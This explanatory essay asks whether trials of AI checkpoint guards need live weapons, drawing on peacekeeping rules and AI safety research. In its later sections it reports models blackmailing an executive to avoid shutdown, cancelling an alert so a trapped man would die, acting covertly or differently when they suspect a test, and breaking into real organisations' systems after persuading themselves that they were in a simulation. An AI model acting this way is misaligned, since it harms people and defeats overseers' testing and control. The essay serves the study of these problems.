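# Whether realistic trials of military-capable AI systems require real lethal capability, and the ethical limits of such trials

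## What would it mean to test an armed AI's judgement?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has switched it on. States have argued for more than a decade about whether to restrict such weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that a United Nations conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with a decision to keep working on the question for two more years, without starting talks on binding rules. Part of the difficulty is that deciding whether to attack takes more than recognising a target. Under the laws of war, an attacker must also tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

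Testing an armed AI's judgement is probably hardest where it would stand guard among civilians, in peacekeeping or in enforcing public order. Before giving it that job, someone would have to check that it fires only when it should. Some people argue that this requires a trial with real lethal capability, in which the system's own command is enough to fire a weapon that can kill, because restraint proves little if the system has no power to shoot. Others answer that no test may put that power among people who never agreed to the risk. "A realistic trial" can mean at least five different things, which differ greatly in whom they might kill.

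Testing an armed AI's judgement here means testing whether it chooses rightly between holding back, warning, blocking and using force. Accuracy and resistance to jamming also matter, but a system could excel at both and still shoot the wrong people.

### What a peacekeeping guard has to decide

The United Nations guidelines on the use of force by peacekeeping troops (2017) describe three levels of force. The mildest is authoritative presence, in which soldiers stand where people can see them and tell people to stop. Non-deadly force includes smoke, tear gas and soft projectiles. Deadly force is a last resort against an act or intent likely to kill or seriously injure. Soldiers may skip the milder levels only when an attack comes so suddenly that a moment's delay could kill or seriously injure someone. Before using force, they should be able to confirm that the mission's rules authorise it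 in that situation, that peaceful means have run out, and that the force is necessary and proportionate. They should also be able to confirm that the unit has the means to apply it in a targeted, graduated way, and that doing nothing would lead to death, serious injury, damage to UN property or harm to the mission.

The meaning of "hostile intent" is important because peacekeepers may use force before the first shot if they reasonably believe an attack is coming. The guidelines give three grounds for such a belief: the other party's capability and readiness, evidence that it intends to attack, and what has happened before in the area. A heavy truck on a road with a history of truck bombs partly meets two of these grounds, even if the driver is only hurrying to market.

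Hitting a designated target is a different job from deciding whether to use force. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone in use in Ukraine. A person selects the target and the drone carries out the rest of the attack, including the final strike, so a human has already made the hard decision before the software takes over. The law also treats the two jobs differently. A 2013 expert report from the International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts the rules for fighting an enemy with those for law enforcement. Against an enemy fighter, the law presumes that force is necessary, and its proportionality rule weighs only the harm to surrounding civilians. In law enforcement, the life of the dangerous person is also weighed, and officers must try to avoid using force at all.

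Checkpoints fall awkwardly between the two. The ICRC asked its experts about a car that speeds towards a clearly marked military checkpoint during a civil war and does not stop when ordered. They broadly agreed that soldiers who are unsure about the driver must escalate step by step, but disagreed about why. Many derived the duty from the law of war and others from the law of policing, and some thought the law of war on its own would allow no force while the doubt lasted. The agreement matters more for test design, because the right response is a sequence of steps, and a test that recorded only "fired" or "did not fire" would miss most of it.

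Human soldiers have made this judgement badly, and in both directions. Oppel (2010) reported that American and NATO troops firing from convoys and checkpoints in Afghanistan had killed 30 people and wounded 80 since the previous summer, and that none of the victims had proved to be a danger. Stanley McChrystal, the commanding general, said that many of the vehicles had families in them, in remarks reprinted in Talking Points Memo's *Candor*. The count leaves out any attackers whom warnings turned back, so it cannot show that the checkpoints did no good. *Dangerous feelings* (Gregory, 2019) reported that, at one point, an average of one civilian a day was killed or wounded at coalition checkpoints in Iraq. The US-led command there did not track such incidents until early 2006, when it also began counting cases in which nobody fired a shot, according to Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce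 civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006). A test of judgement would also need to count these near misses.

It is hard to decide what should count as a pass. Inkstick's *How feelings make military checkpoints more dangerous* describes a study of 154 declassified incident reports, in which driving too fast, drifting into the wrong lane or avoiding eye contact could end in a civilian's death. In more than three-quarters of the incidents, investigators concluded that the soldiers had followed their rules on hostile intent, so most of the incidents would pass if the standard were compliance with those rules.

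The opposite error is wrongful restraint. A test that counted only wrongful shootings would miss it, and a guard that never fired would score very well. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (2014) evaluated missions mandated to protect civilians and found that peacekeepers almost never used force when those civilians came under attack. Only 20 percent of 507 attacks between 2010 and 2013 drew an immediate response, according to Associated Press' *UN watchdog*. That figure is a poor measure of judgement, because in most cases no peacekeepers were on the spot. Still, the UN wrote its 2017 guidelines, under which commanders are accountable for failing to use authorised force when lives depend on it, partly to address hesitation.

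None of this shows that an AI would do better than a soldier, but it does lower the standard an AI would have to meet to match one. CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, concluded from similar cases that keeping a human in charge of the decision to fire will not eliminate the risk to civilians.

### Armed AI in late 2026

Most armed AI still attacks targets that people have designated. Drones that use software for the final approach, after an operator picks an area or general target, are now in mass use. As of August 2026, the monitoring group Autonomous Weapons Watch knew of no weapon in routine service that went from radar detection to strike without people, according to Vesti.bg's *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия*. That finding depends on definitions, since *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, lists the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's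 Iron Dome among the systems that select and engage targets by themselves.

Individual uses have gone further than routine service. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cuts them off from their operators. A June 2026 report described ten Ukrainian drones finding and killing Russian soldiers after losing their communications link. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that operators sent the drone towards the station and its software then picked out an object there, apparently the propane tanks. Armed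 robots on legs are at an earlier stage. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* describes a company video of a humanoid robot loading a mortar. None of the weapons in these reports gives a warning or has a barrier it can lower.

### A checkpoint on a market road

Suppose a peacekeeping mission runs a checkpoint on the road into a market town. The layout follows the *UN Infantry Battalion Manual* (2020). Barrels of sand slow the cars and steer them into a lane, and signs give the speed limit in the local language. At least two soldiers are on duty, one searching people and vehicles and the other covering the search with a weapon. Traffic has to keep moving, because a checkpoint that holds up traffic to the market soon loses the town's goodwill.

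In this hypothetical case, an AI guard replaces the armed soldier. It has cameras, a loudspeaker, a barrier and a gun, and it can wait, warn, lower the barrier or fire. About 20 times a day, something ambiguous happens. A minibus with bad brakes overshoots the sign, or a motorcyclist swings out round the queue. A man drives up alone, which the manual treats as a reason for extra attention where car bombs are a danger. That makes about 7,300 encounters a year, and in a quiet year all of them may be innocent.

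Under the UN's levels of force, waiting and warning count as authoritative presence, dropping the barrier as non-deadly force, and firing as deadly force. Every option can go wrong. A barrier that drops in front of a motorcyclist can kill him, and waiting is fatal if the car holds a bomb. The guard also has very little time. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in six seconds, and the guard has to go through every step in that time. The barrels help by giving the guard longer. CNA made a similar point about military operations generally, that it worked better to settle some decisions beforehand and leave fewer to make under pressure.

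### Sensing, deciding and firing

*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, adopts a common definition of a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the result. For an armed guard, these three parts are sensing, deciding and firing. Sensing produces data about the road, such as a vehicle, its speed and the one person inside. Deciding uses that data to choose among the four options. Firing carries out one of those choices. The debate on autonomous weapons more often uses two steps, "select" and "engage", and in *Warfare* the second step already includes the decision whether an object is a viable target. Two steps may be enough for a weapon that can only shoot or not shoot, but they are too coarse for a judgement test, which has to examine the decision separately from the shot.

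The division into three parts is useful because a tester can make each one real or simulated independently. The cameras can watch an actual road, or engineers can feed the system recorded or computer-generated video. The decision software can be the product under test, or a person can stand in for it while engineers check the gun. A fire command can release a live round, trigger a weapon that cannot shoot, or add a line to a log. Of the eight possible arrangements, four include the real decision software, which a judgement test needs. In one unusual but possible arrangement, engineers feed the system a computer-generated attacker while a loaded gun points down an empty range.

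A tester can disable the guard's gun and leave its loudspeaker and barrier working, so that it can still warn real drivers without being able to shoot them.

### Five kinds of trial

The last variable is who stands in front of the guard. Together with the state of the sensors and the gun, it gives five kinds of trial, listed here in rough order of danger to the public.

| Trial | Sensing | Firing | People in front of the guard |
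|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Simulated | Simulated | None |
| Range with a disabled weapon | Real | Simulated | Role players who agreed to take part |
| Live fire on a closed range | Real | Real | None; dummies and empty vehicles |
| Shadow mode among the public | Real | None; soldiers make the decisions that count | Ordinary road users |
| Armed trial among the public | Real | Real | Ordinary road users |

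In a pure simulation, the whole checkpoint is software, and the guard can handle a year's worth of encounters in an afternoon. In a range trial with a disabled weapon, actors drive real cars at a real barrier, and the system can command the weapon, but it cannot fire or harm anyone. Live fire on a closed range, the classic military weapons test, uses real ammunition with no people in the scenario. In shadow mode, the guard monitors the actual market road and records what it would have done while soldiers run the checkpoint. Its warnings and barrier are disabled along with its gun, so the trial can't show how drivers would have responded to them. In the armed trial, the guard runs the checkpoint itself with a working weapon.

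The order of the middle items is debatable, because a stray round on a closed range could kill a technician, while a shadow-mode system cannot shoot anyone. Live fire still comes lower on the list than shadow mode because the people near it work at the range, whereas shadow mode is the first arrangement to involve bystanders, such as people on their way to market.

Real lethal capability appears twice in the table, once with the public present and once without. Anyone who argues that a test of judgement needs real stakes therefore has to say whether live fire on an empty range would be enough, since the gun could kill but nobody would be there to be shot.

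### Real and believed capability

Believed capability is what the system takes its weapon to be able to do, which may differ from the weapon's real capability. The term need not imply anything about machine minds. Suppose engineers remove the firing pin from the guard's gun but leave every status message unchanged. The guard's inputs still describe a working weapon, and if its decisions depend on those inputs, it will decide as it would with a working weapon. Real capability is then zero, but believed capability is unchanged. The dangerous mismatch is the reverse, in which a system controls a loaded gun but takes the whole scene for an exercise.

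Some systems, such as an image classifier wired to a trigger, give the same output whether or not the weapon is real, because nothing in their input describes the weapon. A system built on a language model can make inferences about the weapon from its instructions and surroundings, and may behave differently as a result.

The people on the road also act on what they believe about the gun. According to the UN guidelines, a visible patrol can calm a volatile situation because it has a credible capacity to use force. Role players who know that the gun is disabled may test the barrier more boldly or more politely than a real driver would.

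### Who is at risk

Research subjects are the people researchers study directly, and research ethics protects them through consent and prior review. Staff run the trial and accept its hazards as part of their work. A target is whoever or whatever the system aims at, rightly or wrongly. A bystander is anyone else the trial could harm.

A role player on the range is a research subject if researchers are studying his reactions, and staff if he is only paid to drive the car. A woman driving a minibus with bad brakes along the market road is harder to classify. She arrives as a bystander. If the researchers record how she responds to a warning, she arguably becomes a research subject, though nobody has asked for her consent. Perhaps six seconds later, she also becomes a target if the AI guard misreads her speed.

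## Why think that only real stakes can test an AI's judgement?

The argument for real stakes has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trial of an armed AI should predict how the system will behave in service.
2. How it behaves may depend on whether it has the power to kill.
3. A system without that power gives no evidence of how it would use it.
4. So the trial must give the system real lethal capability.

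Suppose the guard on the market road spends six months with a disabled gun and never tries to shoot an innocent driver. Someone who accepts the argument will reply that the guard never had the chance to shoot anyone. They would also reject a test with live ammunition on a closed range, because a guard aiming at dummies has no power over anyone's life. So if the argument is right, the test must use a loaded gun with people in front of it.

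Much of the appeal of requiring real stakes comes from how we think about human guards. Commanders fully trust a guard only after he has carried a loaded weapon for a while and used it, or refrained from using it, as he should. But every guard has a first shift with a loaded gun, and whoever allows it is relying on his earlier conduct. If unarmed conduct were no evidence at all, nobody could justify that first shift. The human case therefore supports a weaker claim, that armed service adds to the evidence from training.

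It is hard to dispute that a trial must resemble service to predict conduct in service. But no trial copies service exactly, so a trial only has to match it in the respects that affect conduct, and people have to decide which those are. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) discusses a study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie of how American engineers estimated the accuracy of nuclear missiles from test flights between California and the Marshall Islands. MacKenzie argued that a critic can always challenge such a test, and that experts decide partly by convention what counts as adequate testing. Experts would likewise have to judge whether a disabled gun is close enough to a real one, which depends on why power would change the guard's conduct.

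### Good behaviour while weak

The argument is strongest if the system under test has its own reasons to look harmless. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which researchers test an advanced AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. The AI cooperates and shows good judgement, so they let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, then pursues its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. For an AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers, behaving well in the sandbox may be the best plan. The researchers therefore could not use good sandbox results to tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

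Bostrom adds a version that need not begin with deceit. An AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for a long time it does this by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal better. An AI guard could go wrong in the same way. If its goal is to prevent attacks on the checkpoint, it will warn people when it has only a loudspeaker, but once it has a gun it may find that shooting every suspicious car at long range is more reliable.

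The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the problem more generally in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He distinguishes safe inputs, which are situations in which an AI could not bring about a catastrophe, from dangerous inputs, in which it could. Developers can train and test freely on safe inputs, but they need the AI to behave well on dangerous ones, and they cannot check that directly without running the risk they want to avoid. If an AI does seize control, they cannot correct the mistake and try again. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

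An AI might change its behaviour at that point because it was pretending all along, which Carlsmith thinks is probably the hardest possibility to rule out. It might also change without having pretended. In a talk at the University of Texas, Carlsmith (2025) compared this to someone who sincerely believes he would never be corrupt as president, and finds out otherwise in office. His other example is an AI that has never stolen only because stealing has always meant breaking a lock, and that then encounters an electronic lock. An AI guard could likewise hold its fire in every unarmed trial because its status display showed no working weapon, and its operators would mistake this for patience.

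### How far this supports an armed trial

Carlsmith argues that because developers cannot safely test the dangerous case, they need a science of how AI behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another. They would build it by studying how AI systems behave on safe inputs and by looking inside the systems. He does not propose giving a system the dangerous option to see what happens, so using his work to argue for arming the guard reverses his conclusion.

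The stakes also differ greatly in scale. A dangerous input, in his sense, gives an AI a real chance of disempowering humanity. The essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* similarly ties the first critical try to the point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower everyone. An AI guard with a rifle at one checkpoint has far less power than that. In one way this helps the case for an armed trial, since the mission would survive a wrongful shooting and could retrain or withdraw the guard, though neither step would undo the harm to the person shot.

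The difference of scale also badly damages the case for real stakes. Bostrom's AI waits until it is strong enough that resistance would fail. Such a system would gain nothing by shooting a minibus driver, and its operators would switch it off if it did, so it would have the same reason to behave well at an armed checkpoint as in a sandbox. An armed trial would therefore probably miss the threat that makes the argument most alarming. It has a better chance of catching cruder faults, such as restraint that depended on a status display.

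### Is unarmed conduct really no evidence?

The premise that an unarmed system gives no evidence is the weakest of the three. Carlsmith himself offers a counterexample. He is confident that his friend Bob would not shoot him, even though Bob has never held a gun with a chance to do it. He bases this on how Bob has behaved so far, on what everyone knows about people, and partly on Bob's wish to stay out of prison. An AI guard has no fear of prison and may differ from us in ways we don't expect, but testers can put it through far more situations than anyone could arrange for Bob, and can change one detail at a time.

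Developers can also test how well an AI's restraint holds up in new circumstances. In another of Carlsmith's examples, they train an AI not to press a button that would give it more computing power while it works, and want to know whether it will still leave the button alone when it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could leave fans of several other teams out of its training, then see how it behaves when it meets them. If it ignores the button each time, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, it will very likely ignore it with Dolphins fans too.

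Something similar would work for the guard. Engineers could train it on a closed range with only a loudspeaker, then add the barrier, and later a smoke launcher, checking each time whether its judgement holds up as its powers grow. Carlsmith himself cautions that the step into real danger may differ from every step that people can study safely. A guard that coped well with smoke might still do badly with bullets, but its record would be some evidence of its judgement.

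Unarmed trials are also much better at revealing bad judgement than at confirming good judgement, because the possibility of a treacherous turn casts doubt only on good results. If the guard orders its disabled gun to fire on a family in a minibus, it has shown bad judgement, whatever intentions it may be hiding.

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's reasoning to a response some religious believers give to the problem of evil. They deny that people can infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems pointless. On Danaher's reading, Bostrom similarly denies that people can infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe. Danaher thinks this reasoning may be absurd, a local version of David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, in which case careful testing keeps its value. But if the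 reasoning is right, he argues, people should be far more worried than even Bostrom is, and should stop developing AI altogether.

Danaher's dilemma about superintelligence also applies to the argument for an armed trial. If good conduct never counts as evidence, because the system may be waiting for a better chance to misbehave, then good conduct with a loaded gun doesn't count either, and the sensible response is to leave the guard unarmed. If it does count, trials with a disabled weapon can provide some of the evidence. An advocate of real stakes therefore has to explain why good conduct is much better evidence when the gun is loaded.

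### What the system takes its weapon to be

One possibility is that power affects a system's judgement because the system detects that it has power. The treacherous turn, the corrupted president and the misleading status display all work this way. This gives a reason to care whether the system believes it has a capability, but no further reason to care whether it really does. As with the missing firing pin, a disabled gun that gives the same readings as a working one should lead to the same decisions.

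The readings do stop matching once the guard fires, because there is no recoil and nobody falls, and a capable system may work out why. By then the testers have seen the decision to shoot, which is what they most wanted, and they can restore the software to its earlier state before the next car arrives. They don't learn what would have happened next, including whether the guard would have stopped firing once the danger had passed.

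A more serious difficulty is that the system may see through the pretence beforehand. Carlsmith calls such tests "fake rogue options". He thinks they would help enormously if they worked in general, but he would not count on them, because a system smarter than its testers may notice the fake and wait for a real opportunity. Hiding a disconnected firing pin should be easier than faking an opportunity to take over the world, though how easy depends on the system and on the engineering.

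### How people treat an armed guard

Power might also matter because it changes how other people behave. Drivers may slow down earlier for a gun than for a loudspeaker, or panic and turn round, and the guard then faces different decisions.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Robot Peacekeepers*, published by the US defence information centre HDIAC, describes three years of experiments in which a robot peacekeeper with a non-lethal weapon stopped people shopping in a virtual market and demanded a personal possession. In the second year, with participants from the United States, China and Japan, the researchers varied whether the robot also had a lethal weapon as backup. Most people took longer to decide whether to obey when it did.

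A checkpoint guard may have only a few seconds to act, and a driver who hesitates looks much like one who is refusing to stop. Arming a robot guard could therefore make innocent people look more suspicious to it by making them hesitate. A trial with an obviously harmless robot would not reveal this effect.

However, the weapon in these experiments was a picture on a screen. Participants knew it could not hurt them, and although they said they took the task seriously, people facing a real rifle might react more strongly or differently. To find out, a trial needs people who believe the weapon is live. Most drivers on a real road would assume this anyway, at least until people in the town learned that the gun never fired. The trial would not need a working gun, though letting people believe it had one raises questions of consent.

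### Surprises on a real road

A designer can only simulate what she thinks of. Real traffic includes things she has left out, perhaps a funeral procession, or a man mostly hidden from the cameras by the broken-down car he is pushing towards the barrier. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* makes this point about missile-defence software, arguing that complex software becomes reliable only when people use it operationally and correct the errors that turn up, and that even a slight change in operating conditions can bring out new ones.

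That is a strong reason to test the guard outside the laboratory, but a weaker one to load its gun. The funeral procession passes the cameras whether or not the weapon works, and if the guard misjudged it, the log would show a command to fire. Testing for faults in the gun itself, such as a jam or a shot that goes wide, does require live ammunition, but engineers can do that on a closed range.

Only a working gun among people can produce the few remaining surprises, which come after a shot hits someone. A crowd may run towards the victim, or soldiers nearby may start firing too. A guard's judgement in those minutes could matter a great deal, but testers could observe it only after the guard had shot a person, and nobody could responsibly plan a trial around that. Testers would have to approximate the aftermath with role players and accept a less certain result.

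### A small armed trial is still not full service

Suppose the mission gives the guard a loaded gun anyway. One machine serves at one post for three months, while engineers watch and a soldier stands beside the off switch. If the trial goes well, the mission wants to deploy 200 of them across the country, with no engineers and with soldiers who no longer pay attention.

The guards now have much more power than the one in the trial had, so the original argument applies again. Their conduct may depend on the added power, and by the standard of the third premise, a trial of one supervised guard gives no evidence of how 200 unsupervised guards will behave. A trial with 20 guards would have the same problem. Carlsmith makes the same observation about his own much larger case, where an AI that declines one chance to take over has not settled what later AIs will do with theirs. If each increase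 in power requires a new test, the only adequate test is to put all the guards into full service, which is no longer a trial. An advocate who accepts a smaller test is inferring how the guards will behave with more power from how they behave with less, and then has to explain why a trial with a disabled gun could not support the same inference.

The best reply is that narrowing the gap between trial and real service is still worthwhile, because evidence comes in degrees. A guard that has behaved well for three months with a loaded gun has passed a test closer to real service than any unarmed trial. Carlsmith similarly allows that getting the first step into danger right can be meaningful evidence that the overall approach works, even though each later step brings a new risk.

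I think the reply succeeds against the regress, but it gives up the claim that unarmed trials show nothing.

 The question becomes how much a working gun adds to a trial on a real road with a disabled one.

How much a live weapon adds to a trial depends on whether badly designed guards can recognise a disabled gun, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one guard design in ten has bad judgement, that good designs always pass, and that a trial with a disabled gun exposes half of the bad ones. After a pass, the chance that the design is bad falls from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. If an armed trial would expose 60 percent of the bad designs, a pass lowers the chance to about 4.3 percent, one percentage point further. Now suppose instead that every bad design can recognise a disabled gun and behaves well until it has a real one. The unarmed trial then exposes none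 of them and leaves the chance at 10 percent, while the armed trial still lowers it to 4.3 percent. The live weapon's contribution is almost six times as large in this second case, but an armed trial may expose a bad guard by letting it shoot somebody.

The case for using real lethal capability in trials depends heavily on whether AI systems can tell a staged situation from a real one and, if they can, whether this changes how they behave.

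## Do people and AI systems act differently when they think a situation is real?

People often act differently when they think a situation is real, and so do many AI systems, but the direction of the change varies. In almost every experiment, researchers varied what a person or system believed while making sure that nobody could get hurt. The results are therefore good evidence about the effects of believing that a capability is real, but poor evidence about the effects of real capability.

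### Shocks that nobody delivered

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students a live version of the trolley problem, a puzzle in which harming one victim would spare several. Each student, alone in a laboratory with an experimenter, saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding a single mouse and the other holding five. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The timer started at once. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16 percent did not press the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the scene, and 34 percent said they would not press it.

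No mouse received a shock in either case, but the researchers had led the students to believe the stakes were real. The students rated their discomfort at 5.34 out of 7 on average, and 59 of them gave the maximum rating.

The students who faced live mice were less sure that the danger was real. Asked afterwards, they said they had been, on average, 55 percent certain that no shock would come. If belief alone explained the gap between the two groups, those who doubted the shock should have chosen more like the students who only read about the mice. The researchers found no sign of that, but only about 31 students left the button alone, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The ticking timer, the live animals and the experimenter in the room may also have changed people's choices, whatever they believed about the shock.

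Before coming to the laboratory, the same students had answered ten written trolley problems. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, though they did predict how much the students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. This suggests that a questionnaire may be a poor way to test an armed guard, but it is only one experiment. In the team's later experiment with human victims, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), participants made choices about painful but medically safe shocks to other participants, and their hypothetical answers had some predictive power.

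In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had people choose between keeping money and protecting another person from harm. Each of the 20 participants received a £20 note and played 20 rounds. In each round, they could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to someone they had just met, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random multiplier could increase the money they had kept to as much as £200. After each choice, participants watched the other person's hand react on what they believed was a live video feed, but the researchers had recorded the footage earlier.

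These participants kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who only read about the set-up, said they would keep £1.53 on average. Everyone in the first group kept some money at the other person's expense, while only 7 percent of the second group said they would.

Belief in the harm cannot explain all of that gap, because the money was also real in only one version, and the written version left out most of the detail. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues added context to the hypothetical problem bit by bit, and people's answers gradually moved towards what participants did in the real one. This result should encourage designers of armed-AI trials more than any other from the human studies, because it suggests that rich detail can partly substitute for real stakes.

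In the mouse experiment, the live setting made people more willing to act for the sake of the larger number, while in the money experiment it made them more willing to let someone suffer for their own gain. People are also bad at predicting the direction of the change. When FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 people to predict the result of the money experiment, 74 percent wrongly expected real stakes to make participants more protective of the other person. A tester therefore cannot correct for an artificial trial by assuming that real conduct will be somewhat better or worse.

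### Blackmail and a locked server room

The best-known comparison for AI comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where each could read and send email on its own. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair.

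In one variation, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the belief caused the difference, artificial trials could be badly misleading. If a model with these rates believed that nine runs in ten were tests, it would blackmail in about 11 percent of all runs (0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1), about a fifth of the rate when it believed the situation was real.

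That assumption is far from certain, because the researchers did not assign the belief. The model formed it during each run, and whatever led to that belief may also have affected what the model did next. For instance, a run in which the model paid close attention to how convenient the emails were might differ from the others in many ways.

In one scenario from the same study, the executive is trapped in a server room where heat and lack of oxygen will soon kill him, and the model can cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. In the terms used for the checkpoint, the models had believed lethal capability but no real capability, because the man did not exist.

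The researchers acknowledged that this set-up was extremely contrived. The comparison between "real" and "test" runs also comes from the blackmail scenario, so it doesn't show whether a model was more or less likely to let the man die when it believed the server-room scenario was real. The server-room scenario is a poor model of the market road, because the executive threatens only the model and his intent is clear. It tests whether a system will kill to protect itself or its goal, whereas the guard's everyday difficulty is telling a suicide bomber from a driver with bad brakes.

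### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured the ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Each score is the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

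Newer models raise the possibility of a test very often. In one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's own account, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), treats this as part of a wider problem, in which several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

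A model can wonder whether it is being tested without being able to tell. The 96 percent figure has no counterpart for real use, and a model that wondered just as often there would be unable to distinguish the two situations. Constant suspicion might even make a guard's trial more representative, because the guard would be equally suspicious on the market road. But it would then be carrying a loaded gun among real families while half convinced that they were actors.

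Testers most need to know whether suspicion changes behaviour. Anthropic tried to find out by examining its models' internal activity as well as what they wrote. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed transcripts from behavioural audits, and a second model scored the transcripts from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

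Those figures come from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in November 2026. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a response on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a guard that holds its fire when it suspects a test is a serious danger, while one that only writes a more careful log is not. Anthropic itself wants its models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them. A guard's suspicions would hardly matter if it had this property, which cheema calls evaluation invariance.

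AI systems may also be more aware of being tested than measurements show. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own safety case.

### Experiments that change the belief

Some researchers have directly altered models' awareness of being evaluated and observed how their behaviour changed, which avoids the main weakness of the blackmail comparison. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, for covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from a user. Training the models to reason about a set of principles against such behaviour cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

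That looked like a great success, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers raised and lowered this awareness to see how much of the improvement depended on it. Covert behaviour became rarer when the models were more aware of being evaluated and more common when they were less aware. The blackmail figures showed the same pattern but only as a correlation, while this experiment provides causal evidence.

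In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write computer code in one style during tests and another during real use. The difference, a harmless one, was whether the code included labels for types of data. They then adjusted the model's internal activity linked to evaluation awareness, and it wrote code as it would in real use even when its prompt clearly indicated a test.

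The researchers built this double behaviour into the model, so their experiment cannot tell us how common it is elsewhere. But it shows, without a weapon or victim, that changing a model's internal representation of its situation can change its behaviour even when the situation stays the same.

### When an exercise turned out to be real

The most revealing cases were accidents, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions called the environment a simulation and ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. As with the loaded gun in the checkpoint example, a supposed simulation included the means to do real harm.

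In July, Anthropic initially attributed the models' actions largely to their false belief that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that it had been too quick to accept what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Investigators re-ran the model from saved points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

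The investigators also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the preceding story. These copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic calls the original model's behavior biased reasoning, meaning that it interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

This finding weakens every comparison based on a model's stated beliefs, including the comparison between 55.1 and 6.5 percent. If a model concludes that a scene is a test because this lets it finish its task, its intended action has partly shaped its stated belief. An armed AI guard with the same habit might conclude that a crowd was staged just when it had a reason to shoot.

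Other models in the same incidents behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, having assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked far less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so permission seems to have mattered more to that model than whether the target was real. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when investigators re-ran it.

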